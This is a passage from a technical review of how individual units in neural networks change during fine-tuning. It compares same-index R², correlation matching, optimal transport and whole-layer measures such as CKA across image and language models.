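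They also tried freezing the first layers, which keeps their weights fixed during fine-tuning, so R² in those layers is always 1. Freezing improved plain L² fine-tuning considerably, but it still performed worse than L²-SP however many layers were frozen. Freezing helped L²-SP only a little. This suggests that plain fine-tuning damages early units that the new task could have used unchanged, and that letting later units change somewhat helps.

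### When stable units are a handicap

Li and colleagues regard stable units as a success, but Meftah and colleagues, who found similar stability in their word-labelling network in 2021, saw it as a defect. Their network has a single LSTM layer and is far smaller than a modern language model. They fine-tuned it on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases, and finding names.

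For each task they drew their correlation matrix, using brighter colours for higher values. The diagonal stands out in all three pictures, which means that most units still correlated strongly with themselves before fine-tuning. They give no average to compare with the 0.6 from the dog network. Unlike a boxplot, though, the matrix would show two units trading roles, as a pair of bright spots away from the diagonal.

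They also followed individual units through training by listing the ten words that activated each one most strongly. Before fine-tuning, unit 64 responded to plural names such as "Koreans" and "Europeans". On tweets, it still responded to plural names, such as "Titans" and "Patriots". It also responded to "Timbers", a possessive that looked like a plural because the writer had left out the apostrophe. Meftah and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, and they found many other units that were not.

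To estimate how much such behaviour harms accuracy, Meftah and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on social media alone. On the phrase task, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the labels and introduced errors in about 1.7% that the other network had labelled correctly. The fine-tuned networks often made mistakes on capitalised words, labelling "Award", "Charity" and "Night" as proper nouns. This is consistent with the behaviour of unit 169, the name detector that came to respond to capitals, but it does not prove that particular units caused particular errors, since the researchers did not switch any units off.

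To fix this, they placed 200 new units with random weights beside the old ones, and took extra steps to balance the two groups and give the new units a head start in training. On one collection of tweets, accuracy in labelling parts of speech rose from 93.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 95.1%. Without the extra steps, accuracy was 93.3%. The old units dominated, and the weights attached to the new ones stayed close to zero.

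This may help explain why units keep their roles. If a unit already supplies most of what the task needs, little error remains for training to correct, so training does little to push another unit toward the same role. The role could move only if the original unit first got worse at it.

### Channels that control the same part of a picture

Correlations show what a unit responds to, but not how it affects later parts of the network. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) studied those effects in StyleGAN2, an image generator with "style channels", numbers that each adjust the strength of one convolutional channel. They fine-tuned copies of a human-face generator on other kinds of picture.

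For every style channel, they measured which part of the image changed most when they altered the channel slightly. If it was the same part in more than 75% of the sampled images, they counted the channel as localised. The original generator had 260 localised channels, including 62 for hair and 41 for ears. They then looked up the same channel numbers in other generators.

| Generator compared with the original | Channels localised in the same region | Channels localised in a different region |
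|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on painted portraits | 96 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on dogs, then on human faces again | 117 | 3 |
| Trained separately on human faces | 5 | 17 |

The control in the last row shows how much agreement to expect when channel numbers have no shared meaning, and its value of 5 is far below 96. The zero in the first row is equally informative because it means that no channel moved from, for example, the nose to the hair. However, these counts would not show whether two hair channels had exchanged roles.

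Only 96 of the 260 channels passed the test in both generators, far fewer than one might expect if units simply kept their roles. The threshold may be part of the reason. A channel that affected hair most in 76% of images before fine-tuning and in 74% after it drops out of the count, although it has barely changed. Other channels may have spread their effect over several regions or lost it.

Fine-tuning on dogs changed more. Only 2 of the 41 ear channels still controlled ears, and 13 channels for human hair now controlled the dog's ears. But when Wu and colleagues trained the dog generator on human faces again, 20 of the 41 ear channels went back to controlling ears. They conclude that fine-tuning had hidden these roles rather than erased them. The control supports this, since nothing would lead a network learning faces from scratch to put the roles in the same channels. A unit can therefore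 look entirely different after fine-tuning while its weights keep some trace of its old role.

Another of their experiments produced a change of role without any trade. They fine-tuned the face generator on the same faces turned upside down, and two of the five channels they examined kept their function. A channel that had controlled smiling now controlled a receding hairline, because it still affected the same part of the image, where the forehead had replaced the mouth. When they shifted the faces sideways instead, all five channels kept their function, and when they shifted them downwards, four did.

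### Neurons in language models

Since 2025, several studies have compared single neurons in large language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests. Much of the evidence comes from comparing only the weights, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to process any text.

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, compared 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with the neurons at the same positions in its instruction-tuned version. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by a vector of incoming weights, the up-projection. The model's final matrix normally converts the stream into a score for each of 128,256 tokens. Davies passed the weight vectors through this matrix instead and recorded which token scored highest. For 75.4% of the neurons, it was the same token in both models. Unrelated neurons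 should rarely share a top token, unless a few tokens score highest very often.

The top token is a coarse measure of a neuron's role. It can stay the same while everything below it changes, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two tokens that were nearly tied. So the roughly 113,000 neurons with a new top token have not necessarily changed their roles. Davies tested one neuron by intervening on its activation. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 of the base model has "dog" as its top token. When Davies fixed the same neuron in the instruction-tuned model at a high value and asked for the model's favourite animal, the model always talked about dogs, so at least this neuron was still associated with dogs after tuning.

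In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made a narrower comparison of entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is in its next token but barely change the ranking of the tokens. Using the weights of the last layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, then chose the ten that affected all tokens most evenly. In each of five pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families, 8 to 10 of the ten neurons were the same. Picking ten neurons at random from the top quarter of each Llama 3.1 8B model would give an expected overlap of about 0.03 neurons. But neurons that stand out this much are also the most likely to stay on the list after a moderate change, so the result is weak evidence about typical neurons.

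In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both weights and activations. They searched six instruction-tuned models for neurons whose activity helps predict that an answer is made up, and found that fewer than 0.1% of all neurons were enough for a fairly accurate classifier. They then checked whether the activity of those neurons already helped predict made-up answers in the base models.

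For the weights, they measured how far the direction of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights turned during instruction tuning. They ranked all neurons from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least, so a random group would be expected to average 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. The second figure is only slightly above chance, even if it is statistically significant. Because the ranking is relative, it shows that these neurons changed less than others in the same model, but not how much neurons changed in general.

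Davies and Gao and colleagues did not compare the neurons' "gate" weights. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one from the up-projection and one from the gate weights. If fine-tuning changed the gate weights, a neuron could start responding to different text even if its up-projection stayed the same.

The activation test avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues took the classifier they had trained on each instruction-tuned model and applied it, without retraining, to the neurons with the same numbers in the base model. They scored it by how reliably it ranked made-up answers above correct ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. It beat guessing in all six models and all three question sets, and for the Mistral models it exceeded 0.86 on general-knowledge questions. If the neurons had traded places, the classifier would have been applied to the wrong ones.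 Randomly renumbering the neurons would have given a stricter baseline than guessing. The test also scores the neurons as a group, so a few of them could have changed completely without much effect on the score.

Researchers now often take the shared numbering for granted. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is justified because the instruction-tuned version started from the base version's weights. The paper's stated reason, that both versions have the same architecture and tokenizer, is not quite sufficient, since two separately trained models can share both.

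The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in one model exaggerates the gap, but a line fitted to the early heads also had a slope of 1.33. Fine-tuning seems to have amplified something these heads already did. A pure change of scale like this would appear as drift only in the unfitted R².

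Other same-index comparisons have given very different results. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that only 8–29% of the neurons selected for a task were the same in base and instruction-tuned models. The neurons no longer selected after tuning may have changed roles, or they may respond as before but matter less for the task. If they did change roles, comparing neurons by index cannot show whether others took over their old ones. Finding out requires searching the rest of the layer, using optimal transport or another rule for pairing units.

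## The view that units must be matched first

Matching means searching the whole layer for each unit's counterpart before measuring how much the unit has changed. Separately trained networks can't be compared unit by unit without it. For fine-tuned networks, it makes a difference only if units trade roles, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed.

### From correlations to pairs

Matching usually starts with a correlation matrix like the ones Meftah and colleagues drew, with a row for each unit before fine-tuning and a column for each unit after it. Squaring the diagonal entries gives the fitted unit-wise R². Here is an invented matrix for a layer of three units.

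| | New unit 1 | New unit 2 | New unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Old unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Old unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Semi-matching pairs each old unit with the new unit that correlates with it most strongly, and several old units can share a partner. Li and colleagues used it in *Convergent Learning* to compare separately trained ImageNet networks. In the example, old units 1 and 2 are both paired with new unit 1, and new unit 2 has no partner. Dravid and colleagues use a stricter version that keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner, which would leave old unit 2 unmatched.

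Repeats cause a problem when layers differ in width, because a wide enough layer looks similar to almost any other layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example of two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a counterpart for every unit in both. Semi-matching scores each small network as perfectly similar to the large one, but scores the small networks as completely dissimilar to each other.

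One-to-one assignment forbids repeats. It chooses the reordering $\pi$ that makes the total correlation as large as possible:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i} C_{i,\pi(i)} .$$

*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses this formula to match the units of different layers within one model, so that several layers can share one set of weights. Matching the units is a linear assignment problem, which fast exact algorithms can solve without trying every ordering.

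In the example, leaving every unit in place gives a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8. Exchanging units 1 and 2 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2, so the assignment exchanges them. Old unit 1 loses 0.1 because it is no longer matched with its own later self, its best partner, but old unit 2 gains 0.5. Semi-matching leaves two of the three units in place, while one-to-one assignment leaves only one. Yet only unit 2 has changed drastically, with an R² of 0.09, while unit 1 still has an R² of 0.81. One-to-one assignment can therefore count two units as moved when only one has changed much.

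Optimal transport treats this matching problem as moving material from old units to new ones. Each of the $n$ old units holds $1/n$ of the material, and each of the $m$ new units must receive $1/m$. A transport plan $P$ specifies the amount $P_{ij}$ sent from old unit $j$ to new unit $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is larger the more their activations differ. The optimal plan minimises $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}M_{ij}$. If the two layers have the same width, some optimal plan is a one-to-one assignment, with an entry of $1/n$ for each matched pair and zeros elsewhere. The sum of its diagonal entries, called the transport-plan trace, is the fraction of units that the plan matches to the same unit before fine-tuning.

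If the layers differ in width, some units must split their supply among several units in the other layer. Khosla and Williams call this soft matching, and it gives the large network in their example a similarity of 50% to each small one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a layer's width, so soft matching adds nothing there. It would matter for a network like that of Meftah and colleagues, who added 200 new units beside the 200 old ones. Even if every old unit had kept its role perfectly, soft matching would give a score of only 0.5 if the added units were unrelated to the old ones, because half of the supply has to go to the added units.

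### What matching finds in separately trained networks

*Convergent Learning* tests matching in a case where unit numbers carry no information about which units correspond. In the first layer, correlations between semi-matched partners ranged from near 1 to about 0.3. For the best pairs, the pictures that most strongly activated the two units looked much alike. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

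For most units with a good partner, semi-matching and one-to-one assignment chose the same one. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. *Convergent Learning* suggests that one network might use six units to cover variations among human faces while the other uses five. One-to-one assignment would then make five good pairs and give the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner. The study also tested whether a few units together could do what a single partner could not. It predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions in the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty.

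Individual units still seem to correspond across networks. Khosla and Williams compared image networks trained from different random weights while gradually rotating the axes of one of them, so that each coordinate became a mixture of more and more units. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. Rotation also lowered the score when the two networks had different architectures or training sets. If the choice of axes had been arbitrary, rotation would not have changed the score.

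Two networks can have low matching scores even when they represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider networks that represent more features than they have units, so that each unit responds to a mixture. If one network has a unit for a single feature, and the closest unit in another network mixes that feature equally with two others, the correlation between the two units is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ when the features are uncorrelated. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other groups the same features as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, each unit shares only half of its mixture with its best match, and no reordering can raise the correlation above 0.5. In small trained networks with 64 possible features, Longon and colleagues compared how units mixed the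 features that both networks represented, and found that nearly all units had a best match below 0.5.

Fine-tuning could also regroup features across units. A same-index comparison would then show change, and matching would not find the missing roles in other units.

### The claim that fine-tuned units trade roles

Li and Grandvalet, two of the three researchers who proposed L²-SP, later questioned its premise that units keep their roles. In *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020), they and their colleagues replaced the penalty on weights with one on activations that allows units to swap roles.

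At each training step, they ran a batch of 64 images through the pre-trained network and the network in training. They then calculated the cost of pairing each current unit $i$ with each pre-trained unit $j$:

$$M_{ij}=\lVert A_i-T_j\rVert_2 .$$

Here $A_i$ lists the current activations of unit $i$ on the batch, and $T_j$ lists the pre-trained activations of unit $j$. The cost is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, without centring or rescaling. A solver found the transport plan with the lowest total cost, and that total became the penalty. Training then updated the weights, treating the plan as fixed, and the solver found a new plan for the next batch. The penalty applied to the layer just before the classifier and to one layer in the middle of ResNet-101.

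For comparison, they tried a fixed pairing, in which each unit has to stay close to its own earlier activations. They also tried a uniform plan that pairs every unit equally with all the others, which pulls all units towards the average of the old layer regardless of their individual roles. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Penalty | 100 aircraft models | 200 bird species | 196 car models | 120 dog breeds | 101 dishes | Mean |
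|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L² | 83.64 | 80.57 | 90.51 | 69.79 | 86.86 | 82.27 |
| L²-SP | 83.94 | 81.10 | 90.73 | 77.05 | 87.15 | 83.99 |
| Fixed pairing | 83.44 | 82.25 | 90.40 | 77.15 | 86.88 | 84.02 |
| Uniform plan | 84.74 | 81.53 | 91.49 | 71.40 | 86.90 | 83.21 |
| Learned pairing | 85.19 | 82.37 | 91.29 | 77.43 | 87.06 | 84.67 |

The fixed pairing did about as well as L²-SP, and the learned pairing gained another 0.65 points on average. (The dog accuracies are not comparable with those from 2018. The original test pictures are part of ImageNet's training set, so the 2020 study tested on other ImageNet pictures of the same breeds.)

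Li and colleagues then used transport to analyse ordinary L²-SP fine-tuning. For each of the five tasks, they computed a plan between the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of each layer, using 3,000 validation images instead of a small batch, and plotted the trace against depth. For dogs, the trace stayed at 1 in every layer, meaning that each unit was matched to itself in the pre-trained network. They attribute this to ImageNet already containing the 120 breeds. For birds, which overlap less closely with ImageNet, the trace fell slightly. For food, cars and aircraft, it was below 1 in every layer and tended to fall with depth. They conclude that units may exchange roles, "possibly in large proportions", even under L²-SP, which is based on the assumption that they don't.

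The 2018 boxplots of unit-wise R² showed only the dog task, for which same-index comparison looks safest of the five. We can infer little from those high R² values about a network that has learned to tell aircraft apart, and neither paper reports R² for that case. The two measures also gave different results for dogs. In the deepest layers, R² was only about 0.6 with L²-SP, yet the trace was 1. This is possible because a unit can change a good deal and still resemble its earlier self more than it resembles any other unit in the layer.

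The accuracy table is weaker evidence for swapped roles than it first appears. If the learned pairing helps because it accounts for swaps, its advantage over the fixed pairing should be largest where the trace is low. The advantage is large for aircraft (1.75 points) and cars (0.89), but only 0.18 points for food, less than the 0.28 for dogs, where no unit seems to have moved. The uniform plan also beats the fixed pairing by 1.30 points on aircraft and 1.09 on cars, although it doesn't match individual units. Much of the benefit on those two tasks may therefore come from a looser constraint on the units.

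Li and colleagues also tracked the trace while training with their own penalty. It dropped suddenly at the start and settled below the values for L²-SP, except on dogs, where it stayed close to 1. These results are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning because the penalty itself can change the units' roles. If the plan accidentally pairs current unit 17 with old unit 40, the penalty pulls unit 17 towards the old activations of unit 40, and unit 17 may then actually take on that role.

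### What else can lower the trace

The cost matrix uses raw distances, so a mere change of scale can look like a swap. Take two old units with activations (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) on five inputs. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each new unit is an exact multiple of its earlier self and has a fitted R² of 1. The distances are:

| | Old unit 1 | Old unit 2 |
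|---|---|---|
| New unit 1: (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| New unit 2: (3, 6, 3, 6, 3) | 6.71 | 6.63 |

Pairing each unit with itself gives a total of 2.74 + 6.63 = 9.37, while exchanging them gives 2.12 + 6.71 = 8.83. The optimal plan has the lower total, so it exchanges them, and the trace is 0 although neither unit has changed what it responds to. Matching by correlation would avoid this mistake and leave both units in place, because the two old units have a correlation of exactly 0 with each other.

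Whether this happened in the 2020 networks is unknown, but it easily could have. ResNet's normalisation layers give each channel its own adjustable gain, so fine-tuning can strengthen some channels and weaken others without changing their filters. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues also matched units by the distance between raw activations and found that correlations worked equally well. But they wanted to average two separately trained networks, and they judged a matching by how well the averaged network performed. Two matchings can produce equally good averages and still give different counts of the units that stayed in place.

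Another way to remove the effect of scale is to compare where units are active rather than how strongly. Multiplying a ReLU unit by a positive number doesn't change the regions of input space where it is active. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) builds a signature for each unit from these regions, then matches units by solving an assignment problem on the signatures. The method also applies to one network at different stages of training, which would include fine-tuning.

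Near-duplicate units lower the trace even if scale is not a problem. If one unit has old activations of (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and another has (0, 1, 2, 3, 4.2), a change of 0.2 in each on the last input is enough to make them trade places. The trace then counts both as moved, although each has an R² above 0.99. Such pairs may be common. Uriot and Izzo (2020), who matched units to recombine networks in an evolutionary algorithm, warn in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* that many units in oversized networks are redundant or capture noise.

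Silent units are the extreme case, because their activations are all zero and therefore identical. Every pairing among them has the same total distance, so how many of them end up on the diagonal depends on the solver. This might explain part of the difference between tasks. ImageNet has many categories of animals, and a unit that detects fur or snouts has little to respond to in 3,000 photographs of aircraft. Many such units would have activations near zero, so the raw distances between them would be small, and small changes can alter how they are matched. On photographs of dogs, the same units would be active and easy to tell apart. The trace could then be high for dogs and low for aircraft even if fine-tuning had changed the units equally in both cases.

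Finally, units can lose their old roles without other units taking them over. If 30 units in a layer of 100 develop entirely new responses, a one-to-one assignment still has to pair them with the 30 old units left over. By chance, about one of them will be matched to its own earlier version, so the trace is about 0.71, although no role has moved from one unit to another. Using correlations doesn't solve this, since the assignment must pair every unit, however poor the fit.

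Large-scale swapping would also be surprising, since it doesn't lower the loss and L²-SP penalises it directly. Li and colleagues could easily have checked the layer before the classifier by repeating the 2018 test of putting the original last layer back. The 2018 experiments did not involve aircraft, cars or food. On the aircraft network, the test would show whether the units are still where the original ImageNet classifier was trained to read them.

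### Telling a swap from a change in place

To tell these explanations apart, one would match the units by correlation and compare the quality of each match with the unit's own R². This gives two correlations for each old unit, one with the new unit of the same index and the highest with any other new unit.

| Correlation with itself | Best correlation with another unit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
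| High | Low | The unit kept its role |
| High | High | The unit kept its role and has a near-duplicate |
| Low | High | Another unit now has the role |
| Low | Low | The role has disappeared or spread over several units |

Even the third row needs a further check. If units 17 and 40 were near-duplicates before fine-tuning and only unit 17 changed, unit 40 will still have unit 17's old role, although no exchange took place. The correlation between the two units in the pre-trained network would show whether they were near-duplicates. The units have exchanged roles only if each now has the other's old role and neither had the other's role before.

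Researchers should choose each unit's partner on one set of inputs and measure the correlation on another. Searching a whole layer with few inputs can turn up a high correlation by chance. ResNet-101's last hidden layer, for example, has 2,048 units. If none were related to a given unit and activations were roughly normal, the highest correlation would be around 0.4 on 64 images and around 0.06 on 3,000. Recent work on matching already uses separate inputs. Longon and colleagues average their scores over five held-out portions of the data. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, do the same for 35 image networks, and find that soft matching is good at separating families of networks that differ in architecture or training method.

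The closest work to this test for hidden units in fine-tuned language models is *Independence Tests for Language Models* by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), though they wanted to find out whether one published model derives from another. They took 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned from others. For each pair of models and each layer, they found the best one-to-one match between the hidden units, using either their incoming weights or their activations. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which ignores scale. They then measured how closely the resulting order agreed with the original numbering.

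For unrelated models, the agreement was no better than chance. For all 69 related pairs, the probability that unrelated models would agree this much was negligible, and for the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 that they list, it was too small for the computer to represent, below about $10^{-308}$. One of these, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself, so some of the inherited numbering evidently survives even very long fine-tuning.

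But a probability this small could arise even if most units had moved. A Llama 7B layer has 11,008 hidden units, and the test combines 32 layers. By a rough calculation, a rank correlation of only about 0.07 between the matched and original orders in every layer would give a probability of $10^{-308}$. One would expect that correlation if 7% of the units matched themselves and the rest were in random order. The true share is probably far higher, but it can't be determined from these probabilities.

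Zhu and colleagues also devised a test for models whose units someone has deliberately shuffled after fine-tuning. They match the units twice, once by up-projection signals and once by gate signals, and check whether the two pairings agree. The same check could help in measuring fine-tuning, because a unit that has really moved should appear in its new position in both pairings, while an accidental match would rarely appear in both.

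Their method also works when units have been renumbered. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which removed some units and renumbered the rest. Comparing units with the same index would therefore be meaningless, however little each surviving unit had changed. Zhu and colleagues could still identify which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

Other recent evidence also counts against frequent swaps, though less directly. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared how often each neuron was active in a base model and in several copies fine-tuned separately for translation between different pairs of languages. When neurons with the same index were compared, the fine-tuned copies resembled one another considerably more than they resembled the base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have shifted the same neurons in similar ways. Random swaps would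 have differed from copy to copy, so the copies should have resembled one another less than they resembled the base. However, the measure is coarse, because two neurons can be active equally often on completely different text.

People who merge models generally make the same assumption. *Model Merging* (2026) uses matching to combine separately trained networks, but for models fine-tuned from a common parent it treats interference between their tasks, rather than alignment, as the main difficulty. Sweeney's matching experiments on related Qwen models support the assumption for the residual stream.

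Swapped roles seem to be a real possibility, but nobody has yet shown that they are common. The main evidence for them is the low traces for aircraft, cars and food, and rescaling, near-duplicates or ordinary drift could produce the same numbers. Zhu and colleagues have already done much of the work needed to check this for the hidden units of language models. Their assignments list a partner for every unit, so counting the units paired with themselves would give the trace without the effect of scale.

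## The view that only the layer as a whole matters

Fine-tuning can also spread a unit's old role over several units, where neither comparing units by index nor pairing them one to one will find it. Researchers who compare whole layers think this hardly matters, because the next layer uses only weighted sums of units. If fine-tuning mixes two units and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. On this view, a similarity score should depend on the weighted sums the next layer can form from the whole layer, not on how the layer divides information among its units.

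### Two units that become two mixtures

Suppose fine-tuning turns two uncorrelated units $a$ and $b$ with equal variance into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The table shows the activations for four inputs, each measured from the unit's mean.

| Input | Old unit 1: $a$ | Old unit 2: $b$ | New unit 1: $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | New unit 2: $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
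| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each new unit has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the same unit before fine-tuning, so the unit-wise R² is 0.5 for both. Matching new units to old ones doesn't raise the R², because each new unit also has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the other old unit. If fine-tuning mixed 100 units evenly in the same way, each would have an R² of 0.01.

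But the layer has lost no information, because $a$ and $b$ can be recovered from the two new units. Adding the new units and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $a$, and subtracting them and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $b$. On a graph with one unit on each axis, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and fine-tuning has only turned the square by 45 degrees and flipped it over. The distances between inputs are therefore unchanged. Inputs 1 and 2, for example, are still 2 apart.

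### Four measures for whole layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared several measures that give the right answer here. The old activation table is $X$ and the new one is $Y$. Each has $n$ inputs and $p$ units, with the mean subtracted from each column. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

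Regression R² predicts each new unit from the best weighted sum of all the old units, then gives the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explain:

$$R^2_{\text{reg}}=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two tables symmetrically. It looks for the weighted sum of old units and the weighted sum of new units that correlate most strongly with each other, and calls that correlation $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues until there are $p$ pairs. A common summary is the mean squared correlation:

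$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 .$$

Procrustes alignment is stricter. It may rotate or reflect the old table to bring it close to the new one, but not stretch it:

$$d^2_{\text{Proc}}=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert Y-XR\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first divide each table by its own norm, which removes overall scale and keeps $d^2$ between 0 and 2. One can then use $1-d^2/2$ as a similarity.

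Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit anything. It takes the dot product of every pair of rows in the old table, which measures how similar the layer makes two inputs, and does the same for the new table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting $n\times n$ matrices, read as long lists of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

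Most studies use this linear version. The second form gives the same number without building the large matrices, because comparing all pairs of inputs is equivalent to summing the squared covariances between every old unit and every new one.

In the example, the entries of $X^\top Y$ are 2.83, 2.83, 2.83 and −2.83, and their squares add up to 32. $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ each have a norm of $4\sqrt2$, and the product of the two norms is also 32, so CKA is 1. Regression R² and both canonical correlations are also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

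### Which changes each measure ignores

| Measure | Reordering units | Rescaling the whole layer | Rescaling units separately | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted unit-wise R² | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matching by correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Regression R² | Yes | Yes | Old units only | Yes | Old units only |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
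| Procrustes, after normalising | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

"Old units only" means that regression coefficients can compensate for any rescaling of the predictors, but not for rescaling of the predicted units. If fine-tuning preserved some units and replaced others, amplifying the preserved ones increases their share of the total variance and raises the score.

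CKA and Procrustes count rescaling units separately as a change, as that column of the table shows, even though rescaling a ReLU unit need not change the network's function. A measure that ignored both this rescaling and rotations would ignore every invertible linear map, since each one consists of a rotation, a separate rescaling and another rotation, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. They think that would ignore too much. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar strong directions, and distances between inputs, which depend mainly on those directions, have proved useful in other tasks.

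They also argue that if the later layers start from random weights with no preferred direction, rotating the activations they receive doesn't change the range of solutions that training is likely to reach. This is a good argument for networks trained from scratch, but a weaker one for fine-tuning, where the later layers already have weights that fit the old axes.

*POUR* (2025), a study of how to make networks forget selected data, proves that CKA stays close to 1 when each unit's scale changes only slightly. For two uncorrelated units of equal variance, increasing the scale of one by 10% lowers CKA to 0.996, while doubling it lowers CKA to 0.86.

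### Why regression needs many inputs

Regression on a wide enough layer can fit any new activations perfectly, just as a straight line can fit any two points. If the old layer has at least $n-1$ units whose activations are not redundant, some weighted sum of them plus a constant reproduces any list of $n$ new activations, so R² is 1 even if the layers are unrelated. With a smaller number of units $p$, unrelated activations still give an average R² of about $p/(n-1)$. For the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-101, that is 0.68 with 3,000 images and 0.04 with 50,000. A unit-wise R² has a single predictor, so its chance level with 3,000 images is 0.0003.

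Kornblith and colleagues prove that this problem affects every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps, including CCA. Suppose two tables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each have at least as many units as inputs and no redundant rows. Then $X_1A=X_2$ for some invertible matrix $A$, so any such measure must give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same similarity to any third table, whatever values $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain.

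To see how much this matters in practice, they trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, regression R² 45.4%, CCA with the mean squared correlation 10.6%, and CCA with the plain mean 1.4%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The measures differed less on transformers, where all of them did better than chance.

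For regression, the usual remedy is to fit the weights on one set of inputs and compute R² on another. Even then, the fit may be too flexible to reveal real differences. Wu and colleagues used held-out images to test how well each similarity measure separated families of image networks. They subtracted the average similarity between families from the average within families, then divided by the typical spread. CKA, which ignores rotation, and soft matching, which doesn't, separated the families about equally well, scoring 3.91 and 3.59. Linear regression separated them less well.

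### The case for individual units

A measure that ignores rotation can't identify which unit changed, because it doesn't depend on how the layer's activity is divided into units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units with equal variance. Fine-tuning might replace ten of them with unrelated signals, or it might replace 1% of the variance of every unit with noise. CKA and regression R² are 0.99 in both cases. Unit-wise R² would distinguish them, because ten units would have values near 0 in the first case, while all 1,000 would have values of 0.99 in the second.

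The other objection is that the axes of a hidden layer are not arbitrary. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Khosla and Williams found that rotating the axes of trained image networks lowered their matching scores. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why single units should correspond.

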